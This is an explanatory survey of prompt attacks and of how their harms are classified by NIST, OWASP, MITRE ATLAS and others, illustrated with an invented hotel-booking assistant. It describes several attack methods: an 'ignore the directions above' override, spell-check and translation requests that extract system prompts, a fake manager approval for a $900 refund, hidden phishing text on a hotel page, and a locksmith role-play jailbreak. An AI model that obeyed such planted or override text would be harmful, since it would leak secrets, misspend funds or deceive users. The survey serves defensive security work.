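# Manipulated Responses, Leaked Instructions and Bypassed Safety Policies: How the Harms of Prompt Attacks Are Classified

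## What a prompt attack is and who it can harm

A prompt attack is an attempt to make a language model misbehave through its input, usually text but sometimes images or audio. A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. Companies build customer-service assistants, search tools and coding aids on top of such models, and people can attack these products in plain language, without a stolen password or a bug in the surrounding code. A single sentence can be enough, whether the attacker types it into the chat window or leaves it on a web page that the product will later process. Some attacks make the system disclose instructions that its developer meant to keep hidden. Others produce a false answer, an unauthorised payment or text that the provider forbids, and some make it easier to deceive a person.

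The damage an attack can do depends largely on what the developer has connected to the model. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, therefore count the prompts, document search, memory, tools and human operators as parts of the system under attack. They point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an assistant that can write to a database.

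### The parts of an application

The running example is an invented hotel-booking assistant. A travel company rents a language model from a provider and writes a system prompt, instructions that precede the customer's messages and that the customer normally never sees. The system prompt contains the company's rules, including a $150 limit on refunds. The assistant can look up the customer's bookings, issue refunds, send email, and read hotels' web pages, which outsiders write.

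Suppose a customer complains that the hotel shower in Lisbon ran cold, asks for a partial refund and wants a better hotel for Friday. The company's software combines the system prompt, a description of each available tool, the customer's message and the booking record into one long input. The model responds with text. If that text is formatted as a request to open a hotel's page, the software opens the page, adds its contents to the input and runs the model again. If the next output is a request for a $60 refund, the software pays it. This repeats until the model produces a reply for the customer. Everything in the input that the customer does not see, including the system prompt and the hotel page, is called hidden context.

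A system like this, in which a model's output triggers actions through tools, is an agent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same loop and its risk that hostile text entering the input at one step can steer the actions at the next. The danger is greater than necessary in the invented company because the $150 ceiling appears only in the system prompt. The payment software would pay out $900 if the model's output specified that amount.

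The company might also install guardrails, which are filters or classifiers outside the model that check its inputs or outputs. Many guardrails are also language models. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can target guardrails too, and that a guardrail may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

### One stream of text

A model receives all the parts of its input as a single sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words into which software cuts text before the model processes it. Providers insert labels to show where each part begins and whether it is the system prompt, the user's message, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how these roles are ranked. A system prompt outranks a user's message, and the model should use a tool's output as information but not follow instructions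 in it. The labels are only more tokens in the same sequence, and although training makes a model more likely to follow the ranking, no separate mechanism enforces it.

Ye and colleagues tested how reliably a model's internal activity reflects the role labels on its text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which label a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the effect of the labels. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The classifier identified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% when the labels were correct, 83% when every label was removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words.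 Although it had been trained only to detect labels, the classifier was responding to how the text sounded, which suggests that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as much the same thing.

The result matters for the hotel page because text written in a user's style and labelled as tool output still registered as a user's words, with a probability between 79% and 88% in three of the models the researchers tried. In their 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, those that caused the least confusion about roles succeeded 2% of the time, and those that caused the most succeeded 70% of the time. Measuring role confusion this way requires access to a model's internals, so the strongest closed models may keep track of labels better than these figures suggest.

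Could better training remove the confusion altogether? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no training can guarantee it. Imagine an observer who must judge, from the model's internal numbers alone, whether a piece of text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, when both are equally likely. The lowest error rate that any observer can reach is

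$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the numbers for trusted and untrusted text lie. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the best possible observer is wrong once in a hundred times. An error rate of zero requires no overlap at all, and at the point where words enter the model there is bound to be some: "refund" turns into the same list of numbers whether the company wrote it or a hotel did.

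The argument is less secure deeper in the network, where the surrounding text, including labels, has changed the numbers. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not derive, that trusted and untrusted text still overlap there. Measurements by Ye and colleagues give this assumption some support. Even if it holds, the theorem only rules out a guarantee, so a model could still fail very rarely. The theorem also does not apply to designs in which something outside the model decides whether to pay the refund.

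### The name, and the quarrel over SQL

The security company Preamble noticed the weakness before it had its present name. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the company reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. That September, Riley Goodside published his own examples. He asked GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the directions above it and give a joke phrase as the translation. GPT-3 produced the joke phrase, and did so again after Goodside warned in the prompt that the text might contain tricks.

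A day later, the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), after SQL injection, a long-familiar attack on websites. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. A careless program builds a command by inserting a visitor's input directly into prewritten text, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a username can make the database delete a table. Developers of language-model products were combining their own text with user input in the same way.

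Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's input and sends the input separately, so the database never treats it as part of the command. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 model already had separate slots, but injections in the data slot still worked. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, published four days after he coined the term, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no reliable way to prevent prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to his original post saying that the fix looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

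Vassilev and colleagues at NIST still trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, "a similar flaw" to the one behind SQL injection. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published an objection to this comparison by David C, one of its technical directors. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* calls the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced developers to expect a complete fix. Parameterised queries work because a database engine handles commands and stored values differently, whereas a language model processes both as text in which there is "only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking the data for it, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

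David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with lower privileges manipulates into using its higher privileges on their behalf. The owner of a hotel's website cannot issue refunds from the travel company's account, but the assistant can, and it will process text that the owner writes. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that they can ever fully fix a language model. He concludes that they should limit what a successful attack can reach and avoid using language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

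NIST and the NCSC disagree less than it may seem, because NIST's parallel with SQL injection holds for the cause of the problem, untrusted text in the same channel as commands, while David C's objection is about the cure. Pant and colleagues instead compare prompt attacks to the buffer overflow, in which an attacker's data spills into a part of memory where the computer will run it as code. Programs and data share one memory much as instructions and documents share one prompt, and containing buffer overflows took roughly three decades of layered defences. That history fits prompt attacks better than the cure for SQL injection does, though David C would have reservations. He groups buffer overflows with SQL injection, since processors can now tag memory by its purpose and enforce the tag. Developers of language models would need an equivalent of that tag, and the labels in a prompt do not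 provide one.

Models have nonetheless become much harder to attack with prompt injection. Willison (2026) reports a test, commissioned by Anthropic and published in August 2026, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of the company's models in its coding tool. He welcomes the trend but wants more independent confirmation, and he still advises against building systems in which one successful attack would do irreversible damage. Later that month he relayed a researcher's report of an attack on the same tool that worked about 80% of the time. That attack relied on disguised code, though, and the model never followed a planted instruction.

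### Attackers and victims

Goodside typed his instructions into the prompt himself. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is likewise the user of the system, who writes text meant to override the developer's instructions. For example, a customer might tell the booking assistant that management has lifted the refund ceiling and approved $900. If the attack works, the travel company loses the money.

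In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will process, without touching the application itself. The owner of a hotel could hide an instruction on its page for AI assistants to recommend that hotel above all others or, worse, to email the customer's booking details to an outside address. The customer has only asked for a room. Vassilev and colleagues note that many such attacks harm the system's own user. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a series of posts, includes an early version of the same concern from 2023, in which someone asks an assistant to summarise five emails and one of them contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox and then delete it.

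A jailbreak is an input written to make a model break a safety policy, which is a rule set by the model's provider or the application's developer on what the system may say or do. If a customer persuades the booking assistant to explain how to defeat a hotel's door locks, the customer is the attacker and gets what he wanted. Any harm falls on other guests and on the reputations of the company and the model's provider.

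| Attack | Usual attacker | Who usually bears the harm | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The company that runs the application | A customer talks the assistant into a $900 refund |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who controls a page, file or email | The user | A hotel's page makes the assistant email out the customer's bookings |
| Jailbreak | The user | People outside the conversation, and the provider's reputation | A customer obtains instructions for defeating door locks |

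Writers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, which Willison (2024) objected to in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Under his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves, an attack is a prompt injection only if it depends on joining untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. Someone who persuades a model with no application around it to ignore its safety training has therefore carried out a jailbreak, not a prompt injection.

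The distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking is less clear in practice. Natanzi and Tang accept that a jailbreak can be a kind of prompt injection, or the goal of one. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as something the user does, yet list jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection. The overlap causes little confusion as long as "injection" describes how the hostile text reaches the model and "jailbreak" describes which rule is broken. A single attack can be both, as when text on a hotel's page makes the assistant produce something its provider forbids.

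A prompt attack can also harm people who never used the system. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications, and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. The recruiter, as the user, gets a bad recommendation, but a better candidate who loses the interview may suffer more. Criminals can also target a person and a machine with the same message. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found real phishing emails built to manipulate both the recipient and any AI assistant that processed them.

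An injection can also succeed without harming anyone. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, to prepare answer sheets for an algebra quiz. One version of the quiz PDF contained a sixth problem that software could extract but a reader could not see. Both assistants solved it correctly and without violating any safety policy, but the hidden text had changed their task. The same kind of hidden text could add a refund or an email to the booking assistant's task.

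## How prompt attacks are sorted by their result

A hidden paragraph on a hotel's page might make a travel company's booking assistant praise the hotel, email out a customer's bookings or stop answering. All of these are indirect prompt injections, but they harm different people and require different repairs. Researchers, security companies and standards bodies have therefore sorted prompt attacks by their result as well as by their route. Their schemes use similar terms but agree less than those terms suggest.

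### Two early lists

Perez and Ribeiro drew an influential distinction in 2022 between goal hijacking and prompt leaking. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes goal hijacking as redirecting the model from its original task to a new one, and prompt leaking as getting it to reveal the application's system prompt. Success was easy to recognise because a hijacked model printed a target phrase instead of performing its original task, and a leaking model printed some or all of its instructions.

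Goal hijacking and prompt leaking look almost the same. In hijacking, the attacker tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and print a particular phrase. In leaking, the attacker types a few characters that resemble the end of the input, then asks the model to spell-check and print the prompt above. A classification by technique would group the two attacks together, since only the attacker's aim separates them.

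*AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025) keeps the distinction and defines goal hijacking more exactly. A developer writes a system prompt $S$ so that the model performs a goal $G$. A user's input $P$ hijacks the goal if it makes the model perform

$$G' \neq G$$

by following the instructions in $P$ instead of those in $S$. If $G$ is to correct grammar, the model should turn "She are a student" into "She is a student", and an input that makes it announce a hatred of humans has hijacked it.

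Read literally, this definition includes prompt leaking, because printing $S$ is also a goal other than $G$. Goal hijacking covers any departure from the task, whatever the consequence, and prompt leaking is the specific case where $S$ is disclosed. The definition also excludes jailbreaks of a bare model, which has no developer's prompt to depart from. Someone who persuades such a model to explain how to defeat a door lock has broken a safety policy without hijacking a goal in this sense.

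*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that either route can lead to either of Perez and Ribeiro's results. A customer can type the spell-checking request, or a hotel can hide it on its page. The hotel would gain little from hiding the request unless it also got the assistant to send the answer somewhere the hotel could read it, because otherwise only the customer would see the leaked prompt.

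That kind of remote attacker was the subject of Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, who introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection. They adapted earlier classifications of cyber threats and deliberately sorted by threat instead of technique, so that the framework would outlast improvements in techniques and models. Their list has six entries:

- Information gathering is the theft of a user's data or conversations. The model may persuade the user to disclose something, or an assistant with access to email may simply send it out.
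- Fraud includes presenting a scam website as trustworthy and asking the user for a password.
- Intrusion gives the attacker a way into the systems behind the model, for instance through calls to other software or an instruction saved in the assistant's memory.
- Malware covers malicious links, and also prompts that work as computer worms by making one email assistant send them on to the next.
- Manipulated content ranges from false summaries to hidden sources and undisclosed advertisements.
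- Availability attacks make the assistant useless, wholly or in part.

These six threats come from a third party, which explains much of what the list leaves out. Greshake and colleagues described system prompt extraction and jailbreaking by users as existing attacks, but included neither among the six. Deceiving a person appears under several entries. A fake login page counts as fraud if it collects a password and as malware if it delivers a malicious program, even if the same sentence deceived the customer in both cases.

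### The schemes in use now

The March 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks on generative models by the attacker's goal, which can be to compromise availability, integrity or privacy, or to enable misuse. It also applies the first three goals to older, predictive systems, but lists misuse only for generative AI.

- In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and consistent access to the system. A hotel's page could tell the assistant that it may not use its search tool, or set it a long task to finish before it answers.
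- In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system work against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. The output may be a false summary or an action through a tool.
- In a privacy compromise, the attacker gains unauthorised access to restricted or proprietary information. Customers' bookings belong here, and so do the model's training data and the system prompt.
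- In misuse enablement, the attacker deliberately circumvents technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

"Privacy" is an imprecise label for the leak of a system prompt, which may be a trade secret but usually contains nothing about any person. The misuse category is also broad, because Vassilev and colleagues do not divide it by the kind of misuse. The same techniques often work whatever the owner has forbidden. An insulting poem and instructions for defeating door locks therefore count as the same type of failure, even though their consequences are very different.

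Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also uses four categories, which it calls impacts. Goal hijacking redirects the model away from the purpose of the application or the user. Guardrail bypass circumvents safety measures. Information leakage extracts sensitive data, including the system prompt and text the model memorised in training. An infrastructure attack disrupts or damages the underlying systems. For example, an attacker might run up costs with a short request to repeat an instruction 100,000 times, or get an application to execute the attacker's commands.

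NIST has no equivalent of the infrastructure category. It would classify the request for 100,000 repetitions as an availability attack if it slowed the service for others. It classifies manipulating an agent into running the attacker's database commands as an integrity violation, the same category as a misleading summary. Palo Alto Networks' distinction is more useful here, at least for a company's engineers, because it separates out attacks whose damage went beyond text on a screen.

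MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, instead organises its ATLAS catalogue around the steps of an attacker's operation. ATLAS separates the aim of each step, called a tactic, from the method used to achieve it, called a technique. Prompt injection and jailbreaking are techniques, so a reader can't tell from either label alone what the victim lost and has to look at the later steps of the case.

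The best-known list comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August 2026 and describes it as a guide for developers, architects and security teams. Prompt injection again ranks first, SC Media reports, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and the poisoning of data or models. The other five, in order, are unbounded consumption of computing resources, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (which let software search documents by meaning), and improper output handling. The ranking combines a vote among practitioners with records of incidents.

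The ten categories are largely those of 2025 in a new order. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the main name change was from System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure, to cover more than the system prompt. OWASP also distinguished this list, for models used as application components, from a separate list for models that act with tools and memory. The booking assistant fits both descriptions, so its developers would need both lists.

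OWASP's ten entries mix attack methods, design faults and results. Prompt injection is an attack method, excessive agency is a design fault (the assistant has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs), and sensitive information disclosure is a result. If a hotel's page makes the assistant email out a customer's bookings, all three apply. The overlap is not a problem in a list of things for developers to fix, but anyone who counts incidents by OWASP category has to decide whether to count by method, fault or result.

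The table below shows where each scheme places four kinds of result. "Missing" means the scheme has no category for the result itself, even if the source discusses it elsewhere.

| Scheme | Leaked instructions | Manipulated responses | Policy circumvention | Social engineering of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and Ribeiro, 2022 | Prompt leaking | Goal hijacking | Missing | Missing |
| Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | Missing | Split, mainly between manipulated content and intrusion | Missing | Split between fraud, malware and information gathering |
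| NIST, 2025 | Privacy compromise | Split between integrity, privacy and availability, according to the loss | Misuse enablement | Split between integrity and privacy |
| Palo Alto Networks | Information leakage | Split between goal hijacking, information leakage and infrastructure attack | Guardrail bypass | Missing; phishing links come up under infrastructure attack |
| MITRE ATLAS | A form of direct prompt injection, in OWASP's 2025 mapping | Split between the technique and its later impact | Jailbreak, as a technique | Phishing, as a technique |
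| OWASP, 2025 | System Prompt Leakage | Split between prompt injection, excessive agency, misinformation and improper output handling | Missing; falls under prompt injection | Missing; overlaps with misinformation |
| OWASP, 2026 | Hidden Context Exposure | Split as in 2025 | Missing as in 2025 | Missing as in 2025 |

The ATLAS entry for leaked instructions depends on a cross-reference in OWASP's 2025 list. *LLM07:2025 システムプロンプトの漏洩 (System Prompt Leakage)*, a Japanese translation, preserves this cross-reference, which points to direct prompt injection and adds "Meta Prompt Extraction" in brackets.

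Leaked instructions fit most clearly into the newer schemes, while the classification of manipulated responses is the least settled. That category describes the model's output, but most of the schemes also consider the output's effects. For example, an assistant that emails a customer's bookings to a stranger has produced a manipulated response, but NIST would classify the incident under privacy.

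The social engineering column is the weakest. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes misinformation as fabricated or wrong output that people or systems act on as fact. That includes a customer who believes a fake payment warning, but also one who believes an accidental error about check-in times, which involves no attacker. This weakness probably exists because these schemes come from computer security, which usually aims to protect systems rather than the people outside them who are deceived.

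### Why one incident gets several labels

NIST's index of attacks lists prompt injection under all four goals and indirect prompt injection under three: availability, integrity and privacy. Vassilev and colleagues explain that attacks are repeated because one technique can serve different goals. For example, a request to repeat everything above may yield the system prompt in one application and rows from a customer database in another, depending on what the software has just put into the input. When Palo Alto Networks matched three weaknesses of agents to its four impacts, two of the weaknesses also led to more than one impact.

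Some researchers classify the results of prompt attacks as techniques. *AprielGuard* (2025) lists prompt leakage beside "ignore previous instructions" as a technique of prompt injection, and puts goal hijacking under a strategy called re-storying. These labels can help a developer find the phrasing that got past a filter, but they don't help much in working out whether a customer lost anything.

A single incident can fall into several categories. In a scenario from OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, a system prompt forbids offensive content, external links and running code. The attacker extracts the prompt, then uses prompt injection to bypass its rules and run code on the application's machine. Under Palo Alto Networks' categories, these stages would be information leakage, guardrail bypass and infrastructure attack. An analyst would need more than one of these labels to record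 both how the attacker got in and how serious the result was.

Vassilev and colleagues give another example, an experiment in which hidden instructions made a model persuade a user to reveal his name, which the model then passed to the attacker. The model's output departed from the user's task, the user believed it, and his information leaked. The researchers call such attacks a blend of integrity and privacy.

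ATLAS handles sequences better because its cases consist of steps, but this makes it hard to compare with a list of risks. *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) coded 52 ATLAS case studies against the OWASP Top 10 and found substantial but uneven agreement. Some OWASP categories rarely appeared in the cases, while OWASP had no category for attackers' preparations or for some weaknesses specific to one kind of input or output. It makes sense for a list of risks to leave out preparation, since an attacker who is still studying the booking assistant has not yet harmed anyone, but a security team trying to stop that attacker would still want to know about it.

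The terms are also used inconsistently. Perez and Ribeiro treated goal hijacking and prompt leaking as the two results of prompt injection. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) uses goal hijacking as another name for prompt injection as a whole, which would make prompt leaking a form of goal hijacking. A reader who compared success rates for "goal hijacking" from the two works could therefore be comparing one type of prompt injection with all of them.

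The meaning of "prompt injection" varies even more. OWASP's definition covers any prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, which includes a user simply asking a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. SC Media reports that OWASP's 2023 description was narrower and closely tied to jailbreaks, and that by 2025 the organisation distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect attacks. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats injection and jailbreaking as distinct techniques that can assist each other. According to *AI Safety Landscape*, a jailbreak disguises a malicious request as harmless, while an injection disguises a user's text as an instruction from the system. A role-play that gets a model with no developer prompt to explain lock-breaking is therefore a prompt injection under OWASP's definition, but a jailbreak under those of IBM and *AI Safety Landscape*.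 Willison's test would also exclude it from prompt injection, because the test requires a developer's trusted prompt.

In computer security, social engineering ordinarily means manipulating a person into giving something away. Greshake and colleagues use it that way when they warn that models could become automated social engineers. Palo Alto Networks uses the term for manipulating the model, for instance by impersonating someone in authority. By that definition, a customer who pretends to be a manager to get a refund has used social engineering, even if no person read the message. "Guardrail" is also used in different ways. Palo Alto Networks counts the system prompt and the model's training as guardrails, whereas a company that reserves the word for separate filters would say that the $150 refund limit had no guardrail.

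OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, available since September 2026, is a partial remedy. It links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and MITRE. A company can use it to find the controls that apply to a known risk. After an incident, however, someone must first establish what happened, and the category names are a poor guide to that.

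### Four questions to ask about an incident

The schemes use different labels but rely on much the same facts. An investigator can collect those facts by asking four questions and then choose a label.

1. Who supplied the hostile text? The answer separates direct from indirect attacks. Vassilev and colleagues make the same division when they distinguish attackers who can query a model from attackers who control material that it will process.
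2. Who bears the harm? It may be the user, the company, or someone outside the conversation. The answer can also be nobody, as with the hidden algebra problem that two assistants obligingly solved.
3. What did the victim lose? This answer settles the main category. The loss of secrecy for hidden instructions is a leak, and the loss of a correct answer or an authorised action is a manipulated response. If the attacker obtained something that a safety policy forbids, the policy failed. If a person gave up money or information because of a false message, the result was social engineering. Loss of the service itself is best kept apart as an availability failure.
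4. What did the output reach? Text may stop at the attacker's own screen, or it may reach another person, a payment system, an email account or a machine that runs code. Palo Alto Networks' infrastructure category and OWASP's excessive agency both depend on this.

For an attack with several stages, the investigator answers the questions once for each stage. A company that needs a single label for its statistics can use the one for the stage with the most serious loss and keep the others in the record. The order of the stages is also worth recording, because the next attack may be easiest to stop at an early stage.

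Suppose first that a customer asks the booking assistant to spell-check the text above his message. The assistant prints its system prompt, including the $150 limit and a line saying that a duty manager may approve exceptions. The customer then writes that the duty manager has approved $900, and the payment software pays it. The customer supplied the text both times, but the results differ. The first message exposed a secret rule, and the output reached only his screen, so the result is a leak of hidden instructions, which NIST would classify under privacy. The second result is a manipulated response and an integrity violation, because the output reached the payment software and the company lost money.

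Under the third question, the $900 refund is better classed as a manipulated response than as a policy circumvention, because the company's loss came from an unauthorised payment and would have been the same if the prompt had never mentioned a limit. The assistant did break a rule that its developer had set, though, and Palo Alto Networks could reasonably call the refund a guardrail bypass as well as goal hijacking. The investigator should also record the broken rule, since the company had relied on it to cap refunds.

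In another incident, a customer asks an assistant about breakfast at a hotel, and hidden text on the hotel's page instructs the assistant to say that her card has failed and give her a link for entering it again. The attack is indirect because a third party supplied the text, and the customer bears the harm. It begins as a manipulated response because she does not get a truthful answer. If she follows the link and enters her card number, the main result is social engineering, because a person has acted on the output. Greshake and colleagues would call it fraud. Under NIST's scheme, it begins as an integrity violation and ends as a privacy compromise. Developers using the OWASP list would find it under prompt injection, with no separate entry for the deception. If the customer ignores the warning, the manipulated response is the only result.

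Finally, a customer tells the assistant that he is training hotel locksmiths and asks it to play an instructor. The assistant explains how to defeat a common door lock, which its provider forbids. He supplied the text himself, and only he saw the answer. No data or money is missing, but he could later use the explanation to break into guests' rooms. The failure is a policy circumvention, which NIST classifies as misuse enablement, Palo Alto Networks as guardrail bypass and OWASP as prompt injection. If hidden text on a hotel's page had caused the assistant to give the same explanation to a customer who wanted a room with a balcony, the policy would have failed in the same way. But the attack would have been indirect, and the investigator would also have to record a manipulated response, because the customer would not have received the answer she asked for.

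## Disclosure of system prompts and other hidden context

In prompt extraction, an attacker gets a model to disclose its system prompt, as the travel company's customer did before he claimed the $900 refund. Extraction works on most of the systems researchers have tested, but the harm depends on what the developer wrote in the prompt and how many decisions the developer left to the model.

### Why models repeat their instructions

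A model can follow a system prompt only if the prompt is in its input, so the text a developer wants to hide is always available for the model to repeat. Only training discourages the model from repeating it. But training also makes models very good at quoting, translating and reformatting any text they receive, because users constantly ask for this. For example, a customer might ask for a French translation of the conversation so far. This is an ordinary request, but the model's copy of the conversation starts with the system prompt, so the translation could reveal it.

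*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides extraction methods by the weakness they exploit. Structural methods put the request in a form that the model's safety training did not cover, such as an unusual format or another language. Persuasive methods exploit the conflict between helping the user and keeping the secret, for example by claiming authority or by starting with a small request and building on it.

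Many developers add an instruction never to reveal the prompt. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, studied why such instructions fail, using three small open models. When a model produces a token, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights have more influence on the output. The researchers compared the average weight on the tokens of the secrecy instruction, $A_{\text{def}}$, with the average weight on the attacker's tokens, $A_{\text{adv}}$:

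$$\mathrm{DAR} = \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}} + A_{\text{adv}}}$$

A value of 0.5 means equal weight. Across 200,000 combinations of prompt, secrecy instruction and attack for each model, the ratio tended to be lower when the attack succeeded, starting with the first token of the output. The model computes these weights from scores that differed only slightly between the two groups of tokens, but the conversion is exponential, so the attacker's slight advantage in scores became a large one in weights.

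This is a correlation, and a model may attend to a request because it is about to comply with it. Yang and colleagues also built a defence that raises the ratio, and it reduced leaks. However, they trained it to refuse at the same time, so it is unclear which change reduced the leaks.

### How researchers decide that an extraction succeeded

If the researchers wrote the prompt themselves, they can compare it with what the attacker recovered. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, used two tests. An exact match requires every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word in the attacker's guess. Because a stray capital letter or space is enough to fail that test, they added an approximate match, which requires

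$$\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(p, g)|}{|p|} \geq 0.9$$

Here $|p|$ is the number of tokens in the prompt $p$, and LCS is the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in the same order in both the prompt and the guess $g$, even if other tokens come between them. For a 400-token prompt, the guess must contain at least 360 of its tokens in order.

Overlap of this kind can be misleading. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, describe a prompt that tells an agent to read a user's calendar, find the coming meetings and summarise them. A guess that told the agent to refuse all three tasks scored 84 out of 100 on a closely related overlap measure, while a guess that described the right task in different words scored 27. Li and colleagues therefore also measure similarity of meaning and count how many of the prompt's key terms, such as operations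 and constraints, the attacker recovered.

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, treated disclosure as all or nothing. They put a random 16-character code in the system prompt, instructed the model to protect it, and counted a leak only if the exact code appeared in a response. Because the code looks the same in every language, the test still detects it in a translated answer, but it misses a code that the model spells backwards or reveals only in part. A leak also proves only that the model followed a user's request over an explicit system instruction at least once. The same model might protect a string labelled as a bank password more carefully.

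A real attacker has no copy of the true prompt to check a response against, and a model can easily produce a plausible fake. The usual solution is to ask many times and see whether the answers agree. Zhang and colleagues sent 105 differently worded requests and trained a second model to estimate, from the agreement among the responses, how much of the real prompt each one contained. When the estimate was above 90%, the guess was right more than 90% of the time on most of the models tested, and 80% of the time on the small Alpaca-7B.

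Zheng and colleagues also judged success by agreement, both between repeated attempts with one method and between different methods. By that standard, their attacks extracted prompts from all 41 commercial models tested, although only one, xAI's Grok, produced its prompt verbatim. For 68% of the models, the "prompt" consisted of a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless, which a model could reproduce from its training even without a hidden prompt. Consistent answers can also be wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one under any method.

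Zheng and colleagues did much better where they could check their extractions. Their version of Grok's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published, where 1 means identical in meaning. Agreement is therefore decent evidence for a product with a long, specific prompt, but poor evidence for a bare model.

A competitor may not need the exact words of a system prompt. *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verbatim theft from functional theft, in which a substitute prompt makes the model give the same answers to the same questions. Anyone can test for functional theft by comparing answers, without seeing the original prompt.

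### How often current systems leak

NIST (2025) cites Zhang and colleagues' finding that a few fixed requests recovered over 60% of prompts for some pairs of model and dataset. That result is now mainly of historical interest. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and some of the prompts treated as secret were the opening messages of conversations shared online. Later studies have tested far more systems. According to Serpa and colleagues, Ogundoyin and colleagues found in 2025 that 92.2% of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to extraction. The table compares the early study with three from 2026.

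| Study | Targets | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 11 models with prompts known to the researchers | At least 90% of the prompt's tokens, in order | 68% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | 41 commercial models | Agreement between repeated extractions | All 41 models, but only one verbatim |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | 1,200 public applications on six platforms | The developer's confirmation, or stable output that two reviewers accepted | 81% to 93.5% of applications, depending on the platform |
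| Serpa and colleagues, 2026 | 363 models from one catalogue | The exact 16-character code | 296 models |

Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring ordinary commercial practice. They took requests that had circulated in open security communities and sent each one ten times to each of 1,200 applications, and 1,064 of the applications leaked.

Serpa and colleagues tested the widest range of models. They attacked with an AI agent that a researcher steered, although one unattended run of about five and a half hours added 59 captures. Seventeen of the 363 models could not be tested, for instance because they handled only audio, and the attacks succeeded on 86% of the rest. More than half of the captures involved a language other than English, most often French. However, the team tried translation first and stopped testing each model once it leaked, so French may lead because of when it was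 tried. The catalogue includes many cheap and niche models, such as those for role-play, though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked too. Fifty models withstood the attacks the team tried, which does not show that they would withstand others.

Stronger commercial models seem to resist longer. Zheng and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 conversational turns for models available only through their developers' services, and 1.3 for versions that hobbyists had modified.

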